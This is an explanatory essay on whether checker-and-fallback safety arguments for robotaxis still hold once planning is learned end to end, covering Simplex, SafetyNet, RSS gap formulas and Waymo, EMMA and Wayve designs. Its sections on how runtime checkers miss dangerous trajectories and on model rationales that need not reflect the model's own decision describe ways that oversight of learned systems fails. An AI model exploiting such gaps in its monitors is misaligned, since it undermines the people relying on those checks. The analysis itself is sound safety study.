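# Whether fallback-based safety arguments survive when robotaxi planning is learned end to end

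## How robotaxi software is built and what a safety case is

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Its software does all the driving, but only in the places and conditions engineers designed it for, called its operational design domain. The software must also handle failures without human help. SAE International, the standards body whose automation scale the industry uses, classes such a car as Level 4. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

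The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its path and its speed at each point, for the next few seconds. Nobody knows how to prove that a planner built by machine learning will always choose well. Developers have long argued that they don't need such a proof, because a separate, simpler component called the checker tests each trajectory before the car follows it, and a fallback takes over when a trajectory fails. According to this fallback argument, the car is safe because the checker and the fallback contain the planner's errors. The argument developed alongside software that engineers built in separate stages and could inspect between stages. Developers are now merging those stages into large learned models, which may leave a checker with less to inspect.

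### A cyclist and a parked van

For most of the field's history, developers built a modular stack, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its results to the next. Suppose a cyclist in a bike lane is riding towards a parked van that blocks the lane, and a robotaxi is approaching from behind in the traffic lane. Waymo (2019) published a video of a similar case, in which its car predicts that a cyclist will leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer. The figures below are made up for illustration.

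Perception turns camera images, radar returns and distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects. A cyclist might be listed as a bicycle 20 metres ahead, just right of the lane line, moving at 5 metres per second. The format is rigid. For example, Autoware, an open-source driving stack, assigns every object to one of twelve classes, including bicycle, pedestrian and "unknown".

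Prediction takes that list and adds where each road user might go next. Waymo (2020) describes software that works out many possible paths for each one and accounts for the fact that a cyclist moves differently from a car. The two paths that matter here are the cyclist stopping behind the van and the cyclist swinging left into the traffic lane.

The planner now has to choose whether to brake. At 10 metres per second, the car is gaining 5 metres on the cyclist every second and would draw level in four seconds, perhaps just as she rounds the van. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, brings it down to her speed in two and a half seconds and uses up about 6 of the 20 metres between them. The car can then follow her until the bike lane is clear. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a trajectory like this as a series of points about a tenth of a second apart, each with a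 position, a speed and an acceleration. The control component converts these points into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The object list and the predicted paths are structured intermediate outputs, which describe the scene in a form that a person or another program can read. If the car clips the cyclist, engineers can find out whether perception missed the bicycle, the predicted path wrongly kept it in its lane, or the planner left too little room. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a real crash with this kind of explanation, in which a robotaxi behind an articulated bus tracked the front half, discarded its own detection of the back half, and drove into the back half. While the car is moving, a checker can use the same outputs to calculate the gap between the cyclist's predicted path and the car's proposed trajectory.

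### The same cyclist in an end-to-end model

Developers train an end-to-end model as a single piece, from sensor data to trajectory. In the simplest version, the model takes in images of the cyclist and outputs a trajectory that slows the car. In between, it computes embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. The model learns how to compute them during training, and engineers don't assign them meanings. This version may respond well to the bicycle, but it contains no entry that reads "bicycle, 20 metres ahead" and no separate forecast of the swerve.

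That makes a bad trajectory harder to diagnose, because different errors can produce the same one. If the model outputs a trajectory that continues at 10 metres per second, it may have failed to detect the cyclist, or its internal numbers may amount to a forecast that she will stop behind the van.

Few current designs have so little internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. It applies the term to any system whose parts are trained together towards the final driving behaviour, and many such systems keep readable structure inside. UniAD, an influential research model, performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction within one network designed around planning. Waymo's current system also keeps some of this structure, with structured outputs alongside the embeddings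 between its parts, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains.

A planner can also be learned without being end-to-end. Autoware's *Planning* page describes a learned planner that replaces the rule-based modules but uses the same stack's tracked objects and produces the same kinds of output. A downstream checker therefore still has an object list to work with. It could lose that list if perception and prediction were merged with planning.

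### Why developers merged the stages

Hand-written interfaces discard information. For example, a cyclist may glance over her shoulder before she swerves. The cameras record the glance, but the object list only has fields for class, shape, position and speed, so the prediction software never receives it. Engineers can add a field for glances, but they would need another for each new cue they notice, and there is no obvious end to such cues. Guan and colleagues describe the wider problem of perception modules optimized for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and of predictors whose forecasts the planner cannot use.

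Joint training avoids this problem. Developers compare the model's trajectory with a good one, often what a competent human driver did, and measure the error. They then adjust the numbers throughout the network, including the layers that process raw pixels, to reduce the error. If the glance helps predict the swerve, training can preserve that information even if nobody specified it. The method also benefits from scale, since a fleet can record far more driving than people could label by hand. Waymo gives similar reasons for replacing many specialised modules with a few large models. It says the old collection became unmaintainable and that large models benefit from scaling laws, meaning they improve predictably with more data and computation.

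It is less settled how much better the merged systems drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that by 2024–25 end-to-end networks had begun to beat modular stacks on performance and passenger comfort, but comfort does not measure how often serious injuries occur. Guan and colleagues add that a common research test of how closely a trajectory matches a recorded human one gives only limited evidence of safe driving when used alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial reason to think so, but the concern about unexplainable failures can be judged separately from his motive.

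End-to-end learned driving goes back at least to the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a small neural network, turned road images into steering commands. NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same with a modern network in 2016. The commercial shift came in 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. That October, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research, Drago Anguelov, on the "opportunity" to build a Waymo Foundation Model. By December 2025 the company was describing that model as the basis of its driving software, simulator and evaluation tools.

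### Three meanings of "fallback"

Suppose the planner, whatever its type, outputs a plan to hold the car's speed past the cyclist. People in the industry use "fallback" for three safeguards that do different jobs.

"Fallback" sometimes refers to a checker. Waymo's checker, which it calls a validation layer, is a separate AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. The company describes it as "a hard backstop". Autoware's developers also keep validation separate from planning. Autoware's *Planning component design* explains that the separate component maintains a baseline of safety even if others change the planner arbitrarily, which is the fallback argument in its simplest form. However, a checker can only reject a trajectory, and a moving car then needs another one to follow.

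"Fallback" can also mean a second planner that supplies a fallback path. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes something similar, an additional computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. But a backup that activates only after a hardware fault would not help if the main computer's hardware was working and it planned a path into a cyclist.

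In the standards, "fallback" means the response that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue its trip, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives its purpose as reducing the risk of a crash. A Level 4 car has to reach this state without human help after a failure or when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for. Webb, Smith and colleagues list three options, which are to keep driving, pull off the road or stop in place, depending on the fault and the traffic nearby. The term "minimal" can overstate how safe the car is, because a car that stops in a live lane can meet the definition and may still be in a dangerous place.

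A single incident can involve all of these, as when the checker rejects the trajectory, a second planner takes control, and the car pulls over. For clarity, "checker" here means the component that accepts or rejects a trajectory, and "fallback" means whatever takes over afterwards.

### Safety cases and unreasonable risk

Before a company takes the human driver out, it needs grounds for believing the car is safe enough, and it needs to set them out so that others can attack them. The usual form is a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out Waymo's version, a table of arguments and evidence beneath each claim. They added columns for limitations and counterarguments,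 to combat the tendency of such documents to gather only favourable material. For the cyclist, an invented and much shortened entry might run:

- Claim: on city streets, the car poses no unreasonable risk to cyclists who swerve round parked vehicles.
- Argument: perception reports the cyclist in time, prediction includes the swerve, and the planner keeps 1.5 metres from every predicted path.
- Evidence: detection rates by distance, prediction scores on recorded swerves, and clearances measured in simulation.
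- Limitation: few of the recordings come from heavy rain.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context under society's "valid" moral concepts. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends this to systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera that fails to detect a cyclist in low sun. As Koopman and Widen describe the practice, engineers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until none is unreasonable by itself. UL 4600 also covers the risk of the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks.

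A robotaxi fleet can have a low average crash rate and still be more dangerous than human drivers in particular situations. Suppose human drivers injure 40 people over some large distance, 2 of them cyclists passing parked vans, and a robotaxi fleet injures 10 people over the same distance, 6 of them such cyclists. Total injuries have fallen by three quarters, but injuries to cyclists passing parked vans have tripled, and a regulator could reasonably call that a defect.

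Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, has not historically weighed a vehicle's net benefit when deciding on recalls. They cite a recall of driving software that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and conclude that beating the average human driver does not guarantee an absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's safety staff are closer to this view than the company's publicity about crash rates might suggest. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) reject a choice between average outcomes and conduct in single events, and require evidence of both. One of their twelve criteria for approving a release covers pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users specifically. New UN rules also require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN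 News, 2026).

Merging the stages affects some parts of a safety case more than others. In the cyclist example, the same claim could be made about an end-to-end model, but it would need a new argument, because the existing one relies on a detection and a predicted path that such a model need not produce. A developer might instead test the whole car by running it through thousands of simulated swerves and counting the collisions. Several of Waymo's criteria already take that form, including one that compares the car's collision avoidance with a model of an attentive human driver. Another criterion involves tracing hazards to causes in particular subsystems and components, which is harder when there are fewer components to examine. A checker that measures the distance to a predicted path also needs another source for that path if the model doesn't produce one. The question for any robotaxi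 with merged stages is therefore which claims in its safety case relied on the stages being readable.

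## The fallback argument and its premises

The fallback argument comes from control engineering and is older than the robotaxi industry. The usual reference is Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which proposed pairing a complex program with a simple one that engineers could verify, and letting the simple one take over when the complex one got into trouble. Sha questioned whether diversity, which many engineers believed in at the time, made software robust. Diversity can mean having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote.

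### Simplex

Sha's architecture, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory line manager who talked management out of a process improvement after the last attempt to change the software had halted production. With Simplex, operators could install new software on a running plant, and a trusted controller would take over if the new software misbehaved. The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart. They invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked, and reported that the audience could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

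*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that BubbleSort, a slow and simple way of putting a list in order, always works, but they can't prove the same of a fast and complicated program. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component lets it rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, then checks the order in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, so nobody has to understand how that program works.

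A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to verify that it is "correct". Simplex therefore tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

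The switch has to happen while the state is still recoverable. A car that is heading for a wall at 15 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 4), or about 28.1 metres, to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second, the car covers another 1.5 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over while the wall is still at least 29.6 metres away. Until then the complex controller can operate without restriction.

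Aviation uses the same pattern. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on control laws from the older 747. The 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which that backup can keep it stable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from 2016 in which the unverified controller was a student pilot. He passed out during a turn in an F-16, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

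### Moving the burden of proof

With a checker, engineers no longer have to show that the planner never outputs a dangerous trajectory. They have to show instead that the checker catches every dangerous trajectory and that the fallback is safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes this division, in which the complex controller need not provide any guarantees, while the simple controller and the switch between them are responsible for safety.

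This is convenient for machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change that controller. A company could then retrain its planner every week and keep the same proof. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended this arrangement for self-driving cars. They assigned every safety requirement to a monitor that uses no machine learning and shuts down the learned software if its outputs or the car's state become unsafe. A failure of the learned software then becomes what they call a drivability problem, in which the car may stop too often or annoy its passengers but should not hurt anyone.

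The remaining proof can still be difficult. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the system is safe only if the simple controller and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) relaxed part of the requirement by replacing the advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs, which allows even a neural network to serve as the backup. But engineers still have to work out which states are recoverable, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching.

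Hobbs and colleagues add that such a mechanism is no substitute for some confidence in the complex controller. If the checker misses one in a thousand dangerous trajectories, the car's safety depends heavily on whether the planner produces one a day or one a year.

Cars also lack a simple controller that can do the whole job, as the 777's can. Bansal, Yu and colleagues, including Sha, report in *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022) that nobody had managed to build one for a self-driving car without essentially duplicating its existing software. Developers have therefore given the fallback a smaller task, such as slowing down, keeping to the lane or stopping.

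### SafetyNet

One early road test of the idea with a learned planner took place in San Francisco. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. They trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving. It was a learned planner inside a modular stack, so it received a list of perceived road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and a route. A rule-based fallback layer then put each trajectory through three checks, in this order:

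1. Dynamic feasibility: whether the acceleration, the curvature and the rates at which they changed stayed within limits that the team had obtained from tests on a real vehicle.
2. Legality: whether the car would run a stop sign or red light, violate another road user's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
3. Collision likelihood: whether the car's planned position would overlap with the predicted position of another road user, or come too close to it in distance or time.

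If the planner's trajectory passed all three checks, the car followed it. If it failed any, the layer generated simple alternatives that followed the lane and held a speed, kept a distance from the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the one most similar to the planner's trajectory. If the planner cut a corner too closely, the car would therefore usually take a slightly wider turn instead of making an emergency stop.

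For the main test, the team ran the software in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving not used in training. The other road users could adjust their speed to avoid the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
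| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness (lagging well behind the human driver) | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The planner collided about once every 11 miles on its own and about once every 217 miles with the fallback layer. That would still be a terrible record for a real car, even allowing for near misses within 5 centimetres, which the simulation counted as collisions. The 217-mile figure is also imprecise, because eighty hours of city driving covers perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 miles, which would include only something like five to ten collisions.

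Simple rules are good at catching some of these errors. The planner tended to treat all vehicles as similar in size, so in one scene its planned trajectory ran into a bus, and the overlap check rejected it. The team also tested planners trained on much less data, which drove erratically on their own. With the fallback layer, their collision rates stayed close to zero too. This is what we would expect if the fallback argument is right, since safety should depend on the checker and not on how good the planner is.

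However, the simulation replayed what the perception software had recorded. If that software had missed a pedestrian, neither the planner's input nor the checker's would have included them, and a collision with them would probably not have been counted. The experiment therefore tested whether rules can catch planning errors when the description of the scene is correct.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, so it was doing a fair amount of the ordinary driving. The distance was too short to draw much of a conclusion about crashes, because even at the simulated rate, fewer than one collision would be expected in 150 miles.

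### How close is too close

A collision check needs a number for "too close". Engineers can pick one by judgement, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived one from stated assumptions. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules, which cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others cause. For the first of these, the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front is

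$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r t + \frac{a t^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}\right)$$

where

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, here the robotaxi, and $v_f$ is the speed of the front car;
- $t$ is the rear car's reaction time;
- $a$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- $b_r$ is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards;
- $b_f$ is the most that the front car might brake;
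- taking the maximum with 0 means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The three positive terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. The gap must be at least the difference between these two distances.

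Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). The robotaxi takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The robotaxi covers 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 metres before stopping and the front car covers 14.06, so the smallest safe gap is about 25.7 metres.

Now suppose that perception overestimates the front car's speed by 3 metres per second. The last term rises to 18² / 16 = 20.25 metres, and the required gap falls to 19.5 metres. A checker using this formula would accept a trajectory that follows 19.5 metres behind. If the front car then braked at 8 metres per second squared and the robotaxi responded as the model assumes, the robotaxi would hit it while still moving at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. So even if the formula and the software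 that evaluates it are correct, the check can pass a dangerous trajectory when its inputs are wrong. If perception instead underestimates the speed by 3 metres per second, the required gap rises to about 30.8 metres, and the checker would reject a safe gap of 28 metres, which is a false intervention.

The assumptions about other drivers matter as much as the measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$. Raising that value makes the rule safer but less practical. At the extreme, the robotaxi would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in this example means keeping a gap of almost 40 metres. This is why they wanted regulators to help set the values.

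### The five premises

For a robotaxi, the fallback argument needs five premises:

1. The checker can see what it must test.
2. The checker does not share the planner's failures.
3. The checker is simple enough to verify.
4. The checker's rules cover the dangers that matter.
5. A safer alternative exists in time.

If any of these premises is false, a dangerous trajectory may get through, or the car may replace it with one that is no safer. All of them were plausible in a modular stack, some more than others.

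A checker "sees" a scene when it receives an accurate enough description of it. In the early Simplex work, Sha and colleagues assumed that sensors could observe the state of the plant. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, turned that assumption into a requirement with a stated tolerance. In one of its examples, the software has to locate a car to within 0.25 metres so that the car can stay 0.5 metres from a wall. Modular stacks made such descriptions easy to get, because the planner needed the object list and the predicted paths anyway. Bansal and colleagues require the main driving software to expose its intermediate outputs to their safety layer, and they note that the open-source stacks Autoware and Baidu's Apollo already did so.

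The case for separate failures was weaker. Sha and colleagues observed in 1995 that identical copies of a program fail together when the design is wrong, and separately written versions can also share faults. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) notes that even a small probability of shared faults removes much of the expected gain in reliability. A learned planner and a rule-based checker at least differ in kind. The SafetyNet planner's trouble with the size of a bus did not affect a rule that measured overlap, and the checker took its forecasts from a separate prediction module that did not feed the planner. But both relied on the same perception, so the premise was plausible only for planning errors, and developers had to handle perception errors another way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object, and Mobileye has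 since adopted a three-part design with a separate guardian and fallback.

Simplicity was the strongest part of the argument. Testing whether a trajectory crosses a predicted path is much easier than finding a good trajectory. Calculating the RSS gap takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The model also treats each nearby car separately and applies the strictest of the resulting limits, so a crowded road only adds more calculations of the same kind. But the checker stays this simple only if another system supplies the scene description. Making the checker more independent can make it more complex, because it needs its own perception software to find a cyclist in raw camera images. If that software is a neural network, it is about as hard to verify as the system it is checking.

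Koopman and Wagner warned that people who build monitors need to be clever about defining what "safe" means. In a modular stack, engineers could start with traffic law, which supplied many of the rules, and express most of the others as distances, speeds and times between listed objects. They could also add rules as they found gaps. In one SafetyNet failure, the car was driving close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback layer did not leave a comfortable distance between them. Vitelli and colleagues found that such failures happened mostly because no rule limited how close the car could get to a lane boundary and because the fallback layer didn't fully allow for uncertainty in its predictions. The missing rule is easy to add once someone has seen the failure, but it is harder to know how many other rules are missing.

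A safer alternative is easier to find for a car than for an aircraft, because a car can stop. Koopman and Wagner proposed a "safing mission", a few seconds of simple driving that takes the car to the side of the road or to a stop in its lane. Another failure is unlikely in so short a time, and "stop the vehicle" is a much easier requirement to write down than "drive across the city". RSS also deals with the timing, at least on a single lane, because its safe gap is large enough that a car that starts responding when the gap becomes unsafe will not hit the one in front. Braking gives less protection against a vehicle approaching from behind or from the side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that no action can guarantee that a car surrounded by traffic on a multi-lane road won't be hit.

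## What a checker can still see in an end-to-end system

The first premise is that the checker can see what it must test. Modular stacks met it easily because the planner needed an object list anyway. An end-to-end model can drive without one, so the premise may not hold.

What a checker can see depends on the design. Some developers train the stages together but keep structured outputs between them. Others train a model that takes in sensor data and outputs only a trajectory. A newer type, the vision-language-action model, takes in images and text and can output a written rationale along with the trajectory.

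A readable output, such as an object list, is accurate if it matches the road and faithful if it matches what the model used to choose the trajectory. A checker mainly needs accuracy. If the object list correctly puts a cyclist 20 metres ahead and the trajectory runs into her, the checker can reject the trajectory without knowing why the model chose it. Engineers writing a safety case also need faithfulness. They want to argue that the car slows down because it has detected the cyclist, since that is a reason to expect it to slow down for the next one.

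### Models that keep an object list

UniAD, a research model that performs detection, tracking and prediction inside one network, still outputs objects and forecasts. A checker can use these to run all three of SafetyNet's tests, which cover feasibility, legality and likely collisions.

In a modular stack, the planner gets information about the cyclist only through the list. In a jointly trained model, it also receives embeddings, which developers include because they carry details the list leaves out, such as the cyclist's glance over her shoulder. The planner may therefore slow down for a reason the list doesn't show. It may also ignore a cyclist whom the list shows correctly, and a checker that reads the list can catch that error. Joint training hurts crash diagnosis more than it hurts checking, because a log showing that the car detected the cyclist no longer proves that the planner took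 the detection into account.

The object list also has to stay accurate. Training that rewards only good trajectories does nothing to keep it accurate, so developers have to train and test the list separately if a checker will rely on it.

### Models that output only a trajectory

A checker that receives only a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds, can still calculate whether the acceleration and curvature are within the car's limits. If it also has a map and the car's location, it can test whether the path leaves the road or breaks the speed limit. But it can't determine whether a traffic light is red or whether the path crosses a cyclist's. SafetyNet's feasibility test and part of its legality test would still work, but its collision test would need another source of information about the scene.

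EMMA, a research model that Waymo announced in October 2024 (Waymo, 2024), shows how little an end-to-end model needs to output. It builds on Gemini, Google's family of models for text and images. The simplest version described in *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu et al., 2024) receives camera images, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, but no lidar, radar or detailed map. It then writes the car's future positions as plain text, one pair of coordinates after another. The training data only has to show where the car went next, so nobody needs to label objects.

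EMMA can produce readable outputs when prompted. One prompt makes it list the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in view, with the position and size of each, and another makes it trace the lanes ahead. These outputs resemble those of a modular stack, but the model answers each prompt separately, so it can plan a trajectory without producing the list.

Two of the paper's examples show mismatches between the lists and the trajectories. In one, EMMA's trajectory slowed down for a squirrel, although the team had never trained it to detect squirrels. A list of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would have given a checker no reason to brake. In the other, EMMA failed to list a distant oncoming vehicle in one frame, just as it was planning to edge left. It listed the vehicle in the next frame, but a collision test on the earlier frame could not have checked the trajectory against that vehicle.

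### Models that write a rationale

Hwang and colleagues also trained EMMA to write a rationale before its trajectory. The rationale has four parts: a description of the scene, the coordinates of critical objects, a description of what those objects are doing, and one of twelve driving decisions, such as "Keep speed, then brake." The last three parts together improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. The driving decision alone improved it by 3.0% and the critical objects alone by 1.5%, while the scene description made no difference.

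A checker could test the trajectory against the coordinates of the critical objects and against the stated decision. The second test would be easy because the team defined the twelve decisions by the car's speed now, after one second and after three. It would catch a trajectory that speeds up when the rationale is about braking, but it would not catch the error if the model missed the cyclist altogether and the rationale and trajectory agreed on holding speed.

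A checker has good reason not to treat the rationale as a record of how EMMA chose its trajectory, because the rationales it was trained on were generated automatically. Existing perception and prediction software identified the critical objects, Gemini wrote the descriptions, and the decision was calculated by formula from what the car did next. EMMA therefore learned to write text that fits the scene and the driving, but this training did not reward it for describing its own calculations correctly.

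EMMA generates text in order, so a rationale can affect the trajectory only if it comes first. Yet Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when the trajectory came first. This also suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to write rationales during training, and that the model made little use of them while planning.

The EMMA team acknowledges that nothing guarantees that the model's readable outputs match its driving decision, though they often did. Readable outputs also take time to generate. A faster version of EMMA, which saved time partly by dropping the rationale, produced three outputs a second. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 3 metres between outputs, so developers have a strong incentive to leave out any text the car can drive without.

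Another approach is to make the explanation part of the decision. Motional, a robotaxi developer, worked with MIT on CW-Net, which explains a planner's behaviour using concepts people understand. By the company's account, these concepts trigger actions such as braking, whereas explanations in ordinary language may sound clear but be wrong. The team tested CW-Net in a real car around Las Vegas with a safety operator in the driver's seat. This would help with diagnosis, but a checker would still need to know whether the concept matches the road. For example, an explanation that the car kept going because the planner classified the lane as clear could be faithful to the decision even if the lane was blocked.

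### The Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo's current system keeps an object list, adds embeddings and also uses a language model. In December 2025, Waymo described how the parts fit together:

1. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings, and the car relies on it for fast reactions.
2. The Driving VLM, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, processes camera images to interpret rare situations. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are still clear, where this encoder can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
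3. The World Decoder takes the outputs of both encoders. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car, along with "signals for trajectory validation".
4. A separate validation layer verifies the trajectories.

A conference slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists objects, embeddings, text tokens and rationales among the data inside the model.

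Waymo's full foundation model is too large to run in a car. Waymo first adapts it into large "teacher" models for driving, simulation and evaluation. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. The student in the car has the same structure as the foundation model, so it should produce the same kinds of readable output. A checker on the road can use only the student's outputs, which may be less accurate than the teacher's.

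Waymo also uses structured outputs like the object list to run simulations efficiently and to score the car's driving during training and evaluation, so it has reasons to keep them besides the checker. If only the checker needed them, they would be an obvious thing to cut when engineers wanted to save computing time.

In its short December account, Waymo called the validation layer "separate and rigorous" and explained that objects and road elements make it possible to validate safety while the car is driving. A reader could reasonably have imagined coded rules that compare a trajectory with a list of objects. Shirouzu gave a similar impression in a July 2026 Reuters report, writing that Waymo combined end-to-end AI with a more conventional, rules-based approach that used code and maps.

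The following month, Waymo called the layer "AI-based". The layer is still meant to be a "hard backstop", but its techniques include reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". The August account also calls the layer independent and doesn't mention the object list.

These accounts can be reconciled. The layer might use a learned model to estimate where the cyclist will be and a fixed rule to decide how close is too close. In that case the limit would be hard, but the estimate that the layer compares with it would not be. If a learned model also makes the final decision, the checker is much further from the few lines of arithmetic that made the fallback argument attractive. Waymo's posts leave both possibilities open, and they also don't disclose:

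- whether the layer processes sensor data itself or relies on the foundation model's objects;
- what the World Decoder's validation signals contain, and how much weight the layer gives them;
- how engineers verified the learned parts of the layer;
- how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many of those rejections are false interventions, and how many dangerous trajectories it accepts;
- what the car does after a rejection;
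- which of the car's computers runs the layer.

According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the car has two computing engines that normally work as one unit, and either can take over if the other develops a fault. Like the backup computer that Waymo described in 2020, this design protects against broken hardware.

The most important of these gaps is where the layer gets its description of the scene. The World Decoder generates both the trajectories and the validation signals, so at least some of the information meant for checking the trajectories comes from the same model that produces them. That information may still be accurate, and the layer may have other sources. But nobody outside Waymo can currently tell whether the layer would have any information about a cyclist the foundation model had missed.

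### Wayve, Tesla and NVIDIA

Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, uses an end-to-end model. Its engineers argue that nobody can write rules in advance for very unusual situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in such cases, whereas human drivers become more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. This is a stronger objection to rules that prescribe how to drive than to rules that only test for a collision. A collision test can work without identifying the object, as long as the checker detects it, because a car needs about the same distance to stop for a bus as for a sofa.

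Wayve says its driving system produces a readable "safety map" of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. A checker could compare a trajectory with those paths, but the map comes from the same system that drives the car, and Shirouzu doesn't report whether anything in the car can reject a trajectory that leaves them. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that the design has to stay end-to-end, be functionally safe and support a safety case for the car's behaviour, which he called an architectural challenge.

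Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's software in Japan by March 2028 and is still examining the system. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called it the "most advanced" but found it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, and IoT Insider reports that a trained driver stays in the car to supervise. For now, that driver both checks the system and acts as its fallback. Wayve and Uber plan to use cars capable of Level 4 driving in more than ten markets, according to a funding announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Without a driver in the car, software would have to do both jobs.

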